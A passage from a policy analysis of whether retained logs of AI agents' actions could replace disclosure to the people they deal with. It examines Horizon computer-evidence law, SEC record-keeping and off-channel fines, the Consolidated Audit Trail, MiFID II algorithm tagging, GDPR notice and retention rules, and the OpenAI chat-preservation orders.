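Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, represented himself in a civil case over about £25,000, lost, and faced a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's costs.

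Parliament made such records easier to use in English courts when it repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section had required a party offering a computer document in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, decided that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette recalls. The Post Office had written to the commission during its review, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The party relying on the computer must then show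 that it was.

A defendant who cannot examine the computer will struggle to produce that evidence. The Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review 'computer-is-always-right' law* quotes Sam De Silva of BCS, the British professional body for computing, who observes that Post Office staff had to prove the system's outputs and logs wrong without help from IT experts.

It is unclear how much of the disaster the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. According to the New Law Journal, the ministry has blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and has pointed out that no change to the presumption protects against a party that misleads the court. The old section 69 was also a weaker safeguard than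 its defenders suggest. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective's testimony was enough to show that a shop's tills were working.

The records came under proper scrutiny only after 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Some inserted transactions could look as if the subpostmaster had made them.

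In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute, but other cases continue. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the UK benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

### What tamper evidence would have caught

Storing the roots outside Fujitsu would have exposed later edits and deletions by its staff. The Post Office would then have found it harder to claim that only the subpostmaster could have changed the figures.

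A new transaction added in the subpostmaster's name is harder to detect, because it alters nothing already in the log. A hash chain would accept it as the next entry. Detecting it would have required each branch to sign its own transactions with a secret key that Fujitsu did not hold. Likewise, if the provider of Ana's agent can add an instruction to the log that appears to come from her, the chain will preserve it like any genuine entry.

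Tamper evidence would not have exposed Horizon's bugs. In 2015 a subpostmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen failed to respond properly, and repeated key presses recorded the transfer four times. Horizon then showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. A hash chain would have protected all four entries from undetected alteration, and might have made a court more confident in them. Checking the entries against a second source, in this case the cash, exposes such an error.

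It also would not have made the Post Office disclose what it knew. Around the time of Misra's trial in 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that made some branches' figures disagree with the central accounts. They recorded a concern that telling branches might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data. They also considered correcting branch figures remotely, but noted that this could raise questions about tampering. The most useful evidence for the defence was in records of the system's faults, which a transaction log would not contain. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be the provider's bug reports and its record of which entries the recorder had failed to capture.

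### Reform in 2026

The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device only records, such as text messages between people. An agent's log would contain both kinds of material, since Ana's instruction is a recorded message and the agent's reply to Ben is generated text. A court may need both to settle one complaint.

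Parliament debated two amendments in 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a more flexible scheme, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The second version addresses the main practical objection to section 69, that criminal courts handle far too much digital material to have every device certified.

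She withdrew both. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in the March debate that the minister seemed determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of legislation. According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited the minister's comparison with other countries, in which France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. The debate left the presumption in place.

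### Imperfect logs and interested custodians

Defenders of the substitution claim can fairly object that Horizon is an extreme case. Courts admit imperfect records every day, including phone bills, bank statements and security footage with missing minutes, and let the other side attack the flaws. A log with a few gaps is often better evidence than the alternative. Without one, a judge would have to choose between the recollections of Ana and Ben, neither of whom knows what happened inside the agent.

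This is a good argument against excluding flawed logs altogether, but it does not show that an operator's log deserves the trust that courts give to a phone bill. A phone company rarely has a stake in whether one customer called another, whereas an agent's operator usually has the most to lose from an accurate record. The Post Office, with its money and reputation at risk, defended its records for two decades.

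A log entry is more credible when it hurts the person who kept the log. If Ana hands over a log that includes "don't mention that", a court can readily believe that entry, because she had good reason to remove it. A log with no instruction about the accident proves little, but the gap still helps Ana because Ben has to prove his case. Courts can penalise a party who destroys evidence, but Ben would first have to show that the instruction existed.

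A copy held by the model's provider would be better, because the provider has no reason to prefer Ana to Ben. But if the dispute is over whether Ana lied or the model invented the clean history, the provider would rather the court blamed Ana. The safest custodian is a party with no stake in the outcome, such as a storage service that holds an encrypted copy it cannot read.

A retention duty based partly on the March amendment could make premise 4 much stronger. Once Ben gave a reasonable ground for doubt, the operator would have to prove that the recorder had worked and hand over its fault history as well as the log. But an expert's examination of the recorder could easily cost more than the $3,000 at stake, and Ben might have no affordable way to find a ground for doubt.

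## What record-keeping duties in finance have achieved

A court can consider a log only if it still exists. According to premise 5, firms with a duty to retain records do keep them, including embarrassing ones. The financial industry has been a large-scale test of this premise for decades. US brokers have had to keep their business communications since at least 1961, and regulators can inspect their archives and fine them for gaps. The duty failed widely when staff at some of the biggest banks discussed business on their own phones, which kept messages out of the archives without any need for tampering.

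### What brokers must keep

The main duty comes from Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The rule covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The text in force in July 2026, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets different retention periods for different records.

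| Record | How long the firm must keep it |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, ledgers and customers' accounts | Six years |
| Business communications, written agreements, and evidence of authority over a customer's account | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | As long as the firm or a successor exists |

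The communications include messages received and sent, internal memos, and any approvals of messages, if they relate to the firm's "business as such". If Ana had been selling shares through a human broker, the firm would have had to keep her emailed instructions, the document that let the broker act for her, and the broker's messages to buyers. Those records are most of what Ben would need to settle his complaint. But the rule does not generally require firms to record phone calls, so if Ana had said "don't mention that" over the phone, there might be no record of it.

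Keeping logs for only three years would also be too short for Ben. In most US states a buyer has four years to sue for breach of a sales contract, so an operator could lawfully delete the log while Ben could still sue.

### Storage and access

Broker-dealers once had to keep electronic records on write-once storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains the alternative the agency adopted in October 2022. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete audit trail. If a clerk changes a price from $50 to $15, the system must record the change, when it happened and who made it, and be able to recreate the original entry.

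Neither option requires the firm to give an outsider a fingerprint of its records, which would expose later tampering by the firm. The SEC relies on inspections and penalties instead. The system must also check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately, but it can only check the records that reach it.

When SEC staff ask for a stored record, the firm must provide it immediately. Someone with access must also have promised in writing to supply the record if the firm doesn't. Before the 2022 changes, this promise, called an undertaking, had to come from an outside company. Now a senior executive of the firm can give it instead, and can appoint two employees as stand-ins. This saves money, but it weakens the safeguard when it matters most, because if a firm is defying the regulator, its executive may well be involved.

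Cloud companies that store brokers' records must give an undertaking. They can choose a version that commits them to help the SEC, or a trustee winding up a failed broker, get the records as far as they are able, and not to obstruct either one. The records can then remain available after the firm closes. A retention duty for AI agents would need a similar provision, because an agent's operator could go out of business before anyone complained.

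Some cloud companies refuse to sign, according to SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the main trade association for brokers and asset managers. One reason, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), is that they often have no independent access to their clients' data. A neutral service that stored an encrypted copy of Ana's log but could not read it would have the same problem. It could not produce a readable copy for Ben, so someone other than Ana would also have to hold the key.

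### Business on private phones

In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent by personal text message, WhatsApp and private email over almost three years. The senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules had used these channels too. In September 2022, sixteen more firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, settled similar charges on a single day. The SEC kept bringing these "off-channel" cases until January 2025.

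An inspector who looked only at the official archives could have found every stored message intact. Write-once storage and an audit trail could not reveal that other conversations were missing, because those conversations had never entered the system.

Much of this was probably for convenience. SIFMA argues that firms need to communicate on the channels their clients use, and many clients prefer texting. But at Senvest, an investment adviser that the SEC penalised in 2024, some staff had set their phones to delete messages after 30 days.

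The SEC, which punishes others for missing records, has also lost some of its own by accident. Its inspector general reported in September 2025 that an automated policy had wiped the government phone of Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency during these cases, and that almost a year of his texts were gone.

Published totals for the penalties differ. SIFMA counts over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion. Gibson Dunn gives the same sum but counts over 100 firms registered with the SEC. The two counts are compatible because one case can involve several related firms. But *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, from the law firm Sidley, puts the penalties at over $1.1 billion for cases brought by both the SEC and the brokerage overseer FINRA.

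Sidley's lower figure probably covers only part of the campaign. It matches the total of just over $1.1 billion that sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC in September 2022. A total that included FINRA's cases should also be larger than the SEC's total alone, but Sidley's is half the size. So $2.2 billion is the better estimate for the SEC's whole campaign. It excludes penalties from the commodities regulator, which fined many of the same banks $710 million on the day of the September 2022 settlements.

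On these figures, penalties averaged around $22 million per firm. That would ruin a small company, but JPMorgan's $125 million penalty was roughly one day of its profit in 2021.

We cannot tell from the number of cases what share of records went missing, because the SEC chose whom to investigate and nobody knows how many private messages there were. But these were among the best-resourced firms in an industry used to inspections, and the practice lasted for years. A legal duty alone is therefore not enough to support Premise 5.

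AI agents should be easier to record than bankers, who can switch to a private phone. Software can route all of an agent's messages through a recorder, and the agent can't use another channel unless someone gives it access. But the people instructing the agent do have other channels. An employee who wanted to mislead a customer could work out the wording with a chatbot on her own phone, then paste the finished text into the company's agent. The company's log would contain the text but no record of how she arrived at it.

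### The argument over reform

The industry argues that the duty is nearly impossible to satisfy. Rule 17a-4 covers communications about a firm's "business as such", a phrase that Sidley says the SEC has never defined. Under the SEC's main guidance, from 2001, whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, not on whether it is paper or electronic. That leaves many doubtful cases. A message like "I am running late" could be trivial, or it could explain why a broker missed a customer's deadline.

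SIFMA also objects that the SEC applied strict liability, holding firms responsible for missing messages however hard they had tried to prevent them. It argues that many texts now replace short phone calls, which the rule was never meant to capture. The complaint that firms got no credit for good faith is slightly too broad, because in September 2024 the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own violations, cooperated and corrected them. But the SEC was rewarding what the firm did after the violations, while SIFMA wants credit for efforts to prevent them.

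Another objection is that the missing messages did investors little harm. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), from the fund industry's association, ICI, quotes the SEC's current leadership as saying that the cases "identified no direct investor harm from those violations". SIFMA likewise points out that the cases revealed only record-keeping or administrative breaches.

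Defenders of the duty value records mainly for what they let regulators discover. Gibson Dunn notes that the SEC has consistently called good records important to its inspections and investigations, and that it updated Rule 17a-4 as recently as 2022. JPMorgan's case shows why records matter to investigations. The bank had often answered the SEC's requests for evidence in other investigations without searching employees' phones. It acknowledged that its failures had delayed the SEC staff's access to evidence and in some instances had permanently deprived them of it.

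This makes the absence of proven harm less reassuring, because the lost messages were the most likely to contain evidence of it. The industry's point still has some merit, since firms in the 2022 settlements had collected messages from the phones of a sample of staff, and the SEC charged no fraud based on them. But the samples were used mainly to show how common the practice was, and they could not include messages that people had deleted.

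SIFMA proposes to limit the duty to written messages about the substance of a firm's securities business. It also wants a safe harbour, a rule protecting firms with reasonable record-keeping policies. As Gibson Dunn describes this rule, a missing message would not by itself suggest that a firm's policies were unreasonable.

A safe harbour is easier to defend in brokerage than it would be if logs replaced disclosure, because a broker's customer gets disclosures as well as the protection of the archive. Ben would have only the log, and if it were missing, the operator's reasonable policies would not help him prove that Ana lied. A law that replaced disclosure with logs should at least make the operator bear the consequences of a missing log, perhaps by letting the court assume that the lost entries supported Ben.

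The SEC's spring 2026 agenda included two proposals to revise the record-keeping rules, one for brokers and one for investment advisers. The agenda labels both "deregulatory", which Sidley takes as a sign that the SEC means to narrow the duties. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the agency scheduled both for October and might clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". The SEC does not appear to have issued either by early December. Agencies often miss the target dates on such agendas.

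The SEC's change of direction shows a risk in replacing disclosure with logs. Within about three years, the agency went from fining firms billions of dollars for missing messages to treating many of those cases as a misuse of its resources. If a firm stopped keeping complete logs because inspectors had lost interest, nobody outside it would notice, whereas a buyer notices when a required disclosure stops appearing. Years later, people like Ben would have neither disclosure nor complete logs to protect them.

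### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Rule 17a-4 leaves the archive with the firm. Under the other main design, firms send their records to a central database that regulators can search. The US version for shares and options is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Each time a broker receives, passes on, changes, cancels or carries out an order, it must report the event and its time by 8 a.m. the next trading day.

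Mandatory reporting handles embarrassing records better than a private archive does. A broker has to hand over its entries before it knows which will matter in a dispute. When one firm passes an order to another, both report it, so an entry missing from one firm's reports can show up as a mismatch. Ben would need a second record like this to find gaps in Ana's log.

The database holds only part of the evidence, however. It can show that a trader bought shares a minute before a customer's large order, but it does not contain the text message that tipped him off. To find the message, investigators still need the firm's archive and perhaps the trader's phone.

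A crash on 6 May 2010 pushed regulators to build a single audit trail. US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the commodities regulator took almost five months to publish their explanation, partly because each market kept its own records in its own format. The SEC formally proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the crash and adopted Rule 613, which required it, in 2012. It approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers started reporting in 2020.

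Even then, the database built in response to the 2010 crash would have missed an important part of it. CAT covers shares and options but not futures, and the regulators' report traced much of the selling pressure to one investment firm's automated programme, which sold about $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price.

The annual cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) rose from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten. An SEC fact sheet (2026) attributes part of the increase to much heavier trading than the agency had expected. A complete log of agents' actions would also cost more as activity grew, and agents could act far more often than the people they replace. The SEC has been cutting requirements since September 2025, when its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall,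 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

The dispute over personal data has gone on for just as long. Early plans would have put customers' Social Security numbers and dates of birth into the database, but the SEC dropped both in 2020. In February 2025 it let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. Randall reports that the SEC made the end of personal-data reporting permanent in 2026, and that calls to remove more data had grown after the SEC itself mishandled sensitive data.

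The database drew two main objections. The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition, called it a "honeypot" that exposed investors to foreign state hackers and warrantless surveillance. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce would have objected even to a perfectly secure database. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, she defended people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

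The arrangement that followed the 2025 exemption was a sensible compromise. A code still linked an investor's trades across brokers, but regulators had to ask a broker for the investor's name. This preserved much of the database's value for spotting suspicious patterns and made it harder to look up what a particular person had bought. It also made investigations depend on brokers' own records again.

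Opponents have challenged both the database's funding and its legality in court. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, contested a 2023 order that let the exchanges pass the costs on to brokers. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the order because the SEC had not justified it properly or updated its economic analysis. In a separate suit filed in Texas in 2024, investors argue that Congress never authorised the database and that collecting everyone's trades violates the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

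In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (April 2026), the SEC asked for public comment on the whole system. It received hundreds of replies, according to Roland in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026). On 20 November, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data, but to the SEC or a body it chose. Randall puts the expected saving at more than $100 million a year. Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027, so the existing system remains in place for now.

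Congress would pay for the new system out of the SEC's budget. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX among those that had supported public funding. The change would largely end the dispute over fees, but the constitutional dispute would remain because the government would still collect records of trades by people it did not suspect of wrongdoing. The log would also depend on annual budget decisions. The SEC had just reopened after a long government shutdown when it received SIFMA's letter on record-keeping in late 2025.

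The proposal includes rules for the clocks that timestamp entries. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, but those used only for manual orders and certain allocation reports could be off by up to a second. Firms would check the clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. A court that doubted the times in a log could then consult a record of the clock's accuracy. Few small operators of AI agents could provide similar records.

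### Why brokers must disclose as well

Despite all these records, brokers must still tell customers a good deal in advance. They must give ordinary investors Form CRS, a short summary of their services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. The form is due by the first recommendation, the first order or the opening of an account, whichever comes first. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep a copy for at least six years, along with a record of when each investor received it.

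The record is evidence of what the firm disclosed. If a customer complains that nobody told her about a fee, the firm can show which version of the form she got and when. Without the record, a dishonest firm could claim to have sent a form it never sent. The customer still needs the form, because otherwise she would learn about the fee too late to choose another broker, however well the firm had documented it.

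Trade confirmations work in a similar way. By the time a trade settles, the broker must tell the customer in writing whether it acted as her agent or traded with her on its own account. If it acted as her agent, it must also name the other party or offer to do so on request. The broker keeps copies of the confirmations for three years. The customer therefore has a right to ask whom she dealt with, without having to sue first.

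The European Union has a closer precedent for AI disclosure. Its main law on securities trading, MiFID II, requires trading venues to be able to tell which orders came from algorithms. Trading firms must mark those orders and identify the algorithm behind each one. The technical standards require a different identifier for each set of program code or trading strategy. A firm must use each identifier consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

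For the venue's record, the firm also separately identifies the person or algorithm that decided to trade and the one that decided how to carry out the trade. For example, a manager might decide to buy 10,000 shares and an algorithm might split the purchase into 200 small orders. The venue keeps the record for at least five years and gives it to regulators on request.

A trading firm has to state who made a decision when it sends the order, before anyone knows whether the trade will go wrong. This makes the declaration more credible than one made after a complaint. A similar declaration would be very useful in Ana's case, where the operator's log may not show who decided to hide the accident. But Ana could falsely name the agent, and a code identifying an algorithm doesn't show what its user told it.

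The trader on the other side does not see the algorithm's code. On most exchanges, a buyer does not learn who the seller is or whether software placed the order, but regulators can find out later from the records. This is the closest finance comes to replacing disclosure with retained logs, and people who defend that substitution can fairly cite it.

However, anonymous trading works for reasons that do not apply to Ben. One ordinary share in a company is as good as another, the current price is public, and a clearing house guarantees the trade, so neither side has to worry about whether the other will pay. The buyer also doesn't rely on anything the seller tells him. Ben is buying one particular used car, and its value to him depends on whether he can believe what the seller writes. The precedent supports keeping an agent's identity from the counterparty when the goods are standard and a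 reliable third party guarantees the deal, but it gives little support to concealing the use of an agent in a negotiation over facts that only the seller knows.

If a faulty algorithm floods an anonymous exchange with orders, the exchange can still identify and stop it during trading, but only because the trading firm sends the algorithm's identifying code with each order.

### AI agents in brokerage firms

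FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to other tools. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, has a section on AI agents but creates no special duty to log what they do. It suggests that firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new regulatory or supervisory issues, and lists "how to track agent actions and decisions" among the considerations this "may include".

The wording on logs is just as conditional. For generative AI in general, monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", as well as tracking which version of a model a firm used and when. A brokerage that kept no separate log of its agent's tool calls would not break any rule in this report, though it might break a rule elsewhere. If the agent emailed a customer about a trade, Rule 17a-4 would already require the firm to keep the email.

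It is less clear whether the firm must keep the instruction behind the email, because the phrase "business as such" does not settle it. If an employee tells an agent to "stress the returns and leave out the fees", a regulator could reasonably call that a communication about the firm's business. The firm could answer that the employee was operating software, not communicating with anyone.

SIFMA's proposal would settle this in the firms' favour by excluding from the retention duty "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools", on the ground that these are not communications between people. SIFMA has a fair point about volume, since staff may type thousands of requests a day that have no bearing on any customer. But the exclusion would also cover the sentence about the fees, which is the best evidence of who meant to mislead the customer.

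The proposal could even leave out some messages that reach customers. According to Gibson Dunn, the duty would cover a broker's communications only if at least one person involved had to be registered with the firm. An email that an AI agent wrote and sent by itself might not meet that condition. The SEC could fix this by treating an AI agent's message as one from the employee who supervises it, and by requiring firms to keep the instructions that led to messages to customers.

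## What a complete log costs in privacy

The entries most useful for settling a dispute, such as Ana's instructions to her agent, are often the most private. Premise 6 is that the loss of privacy from keeping them is acceptable. For a single car sale the loss looks small, but a retention duty would cover every sale, and it would cover people who don't know that a log exists.

### What each duty puts on file

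AI disclosure takes one sentence with no personal data, such as "You are dealing with an AI system." Identity disclosure adds a name. A log that could settle the dispute over the car would hold Ana's instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions, the web pages it read and all forty messages. Those messages include Ben's remarks that his old car has died and that he starts a new job on Monday.

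*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further, recommending that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls and reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their recorder, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The *Consensus* also calls for an interface that lets users inspect what their agents did, which would help Ana but not Ben.

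Much of this material would exist anyway. Ben has the messages on his phone, and Ana probably has them in her email account. A retention duty would add the instructions and notes, put everything in one place, and stop anyone from deleting it for years. If one sale in 200 led to a complaint (an invented figure), the duty would preserve 199 other conversations for each one that somebody needed.

### What European data protection law requires

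Suppose Ana and Ben live in France, and a company runs Ana's agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts what Ana does for purely personal purposes, but it applies to the company.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of collecting it. How much this excludes depends on how the company describes its purpose. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents C-Trace, a program that checks an agent's events against four GDPR principles. C-Trace labels each event with its purposes and the categories of personal data it contains. One check allows a category if it is necessary for at least one of those purposes. If the only purpose is to sell a car, details of Ben's new job should fail this check. If the company adds "settling later disputes" as a purpose, they could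 pass, because nobody knows in advance what a dispute will be about.

Storage limitation, also in Article 5, means that a firm may keep data that identifies people only as long as the data's purpose requires. That period is hard to set for a used car, because French law gives a buyer two years to sue from the discovery of a hidden defect, and Ben might discover the accident long after the sale. To cover every possible claim, the firm would have to keep the log for many years.

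A retention law would give the company a legal basis for keeping the log, but Article 6 requires such a law to be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The law would also largely override the right to erasure in Article 17, which does not apply to data that EU or national law requires a firm to keep. If Ben learned of the log and asked the company to delete his messages, it could refuse. Once the retention period ended, he might instead want the messages kept, and Article 18 would let him insist on that if he needed them for a legal claim.

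The duty to give notice is the biggest problem for the claim that logs can replace disclosure. When a company collects data directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person at the time who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive the data and how long the data will be kept. In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors, reasoning that later notice could allow hidden surveillance. The company recording Ben's messages is in a similar position.

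The company might be able to give this notice without mentioning AI, since Article 13 requires information about automation only for certain decisions with serious effects. It could write, "Example SAS records this conversation and keeps it for three years in case of a dispute." But that sentence names the operator, which is a form of identity disclosure, and Ben would probably wonder why a company was recording his chat with a private seller. If he asked, the company would have to disclose the agent or mislead him. If the notice stated the purpose more fully, by saying that the record shows what an AI agent did for its user, it would disclose the agent immediately.

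In Europe, then, keeping the log lawfully requires much of the disclosure that the log was meant to replace. Article 23 allows lawmakers to restrict the right to notice for purposes such as enforcing civil claims, but only where necessary and proportionate. A secret record of Ben's messages would be hard to justify as necessary when one sentence would inform him.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 13, but some state laws restrict secret recording. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let customers of companies such as Verizon pursue a claim that Google's AI software had listened to their service calls without their consent.

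### The EU court's objections to blanket retention

The Court of Justice has spent more than a decade on a closely related question, whether the law may require companies to keep records of everyone's communications in case the authorities need them. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime, set no proper limits on who could see the data, and did not tie the retention period to how useful the data was. They wrote that such records could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and make them feel constantly watched.

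In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied the same reasoning to national laws and ruled out general retention even for fighting serious crime. Governments could still require retention targeted at particular people or places. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed general retention for a limited time in the face of a serious threat to national security. It also let authorities, once an investigation began, order companies to preserve data they already held. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law even though the law required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and most other data for ten. The court has since relaxed its position on internet addresses. In 2024, it allowed France to use them against online copyright infringement, provided that companies stored them strictly apart from other data.

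These cases concern telecommunications laws, so they would not apply directly to an agent log. A company that chose to log its own agent's work would mainly have to satisfy the GDPR. But phone companies are private firms too, and the court intervened because the law compelled them to keep the records. The claim that logs can replace disclosure also depends on a legal requirement to keep them.

An agent log like Ana's is more intrusive than phone records in that it consists mostly of content. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not cover the content of communications. The purpose of Ana's log is also weaker, since the court has ranked purposes by importance, and a dispute about a car comes well below national security.

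The log would, however, cover only dealings with agents, not every call and message in the country, and one party to the conversation would keep it, as people keep letters. The EU's MiFID II rules already require investment firms to record phone calls about clients' orders and keep the recordings for at least five years. That duty covers a narrow class of conversations, and firms must tell clients about the recording beforehand. The same reasoning could probably justify a duty to log an agent's sales and contracts, with notice, but probably not a secret log of everything every agent writes, especially once agents handle a large share of ordinary correspondence. Critics would then object, as they did to the Consolidated Audit Trail, that the state was collecting records about people it didn't suspect of anything.

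### The New York Times and ChatGPT's deleted chats

A lawsuit in New York shows how a log kept for one purpose can become evidence in a dispute about something else. In December 2023, The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for using its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversations because these might show the system reproducing their work.

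OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January she had refused to order "wholesale preservation" and had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats instead. She issued the May order when OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so voluntarily.

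Three days later Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider. The company had argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it still held. Wang replied that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete their chats, in which case the deleted conversations would be more likely than the rest to show such use. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order for a similar reason, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

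The order affected people using ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered content from OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, unless the customer had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If Ana's agent had run on the API in the summer of 2025, the order could have covered Ben's messages too, even though he would have had no OpenAI account, no button to delete them and no reason to follow the case.

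The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the chats came from. The preservation order had previously applied to Europeans' chats too, although the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU and national law. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

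The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes an initial demand for 1.4 billion. The two sides eventually focused on 20 million consumer chats, selected at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that the chats were highly personal and came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. It offered instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations that might contain the newspaper's text. The publishers refused, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifying details removed.

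Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that he acknowledged users' "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and an existing court order restricted what the publishers could do with the evidence. He also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because the users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI. This last argument would be weak against Ben, who thought he was writing to Ana.

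Critics of OpenAI say it should not have held so much data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that minimising data means not keeping it longer than necessary. The criticism is fair when a company chooses its own retention period, but a retention duty would remove that choice.

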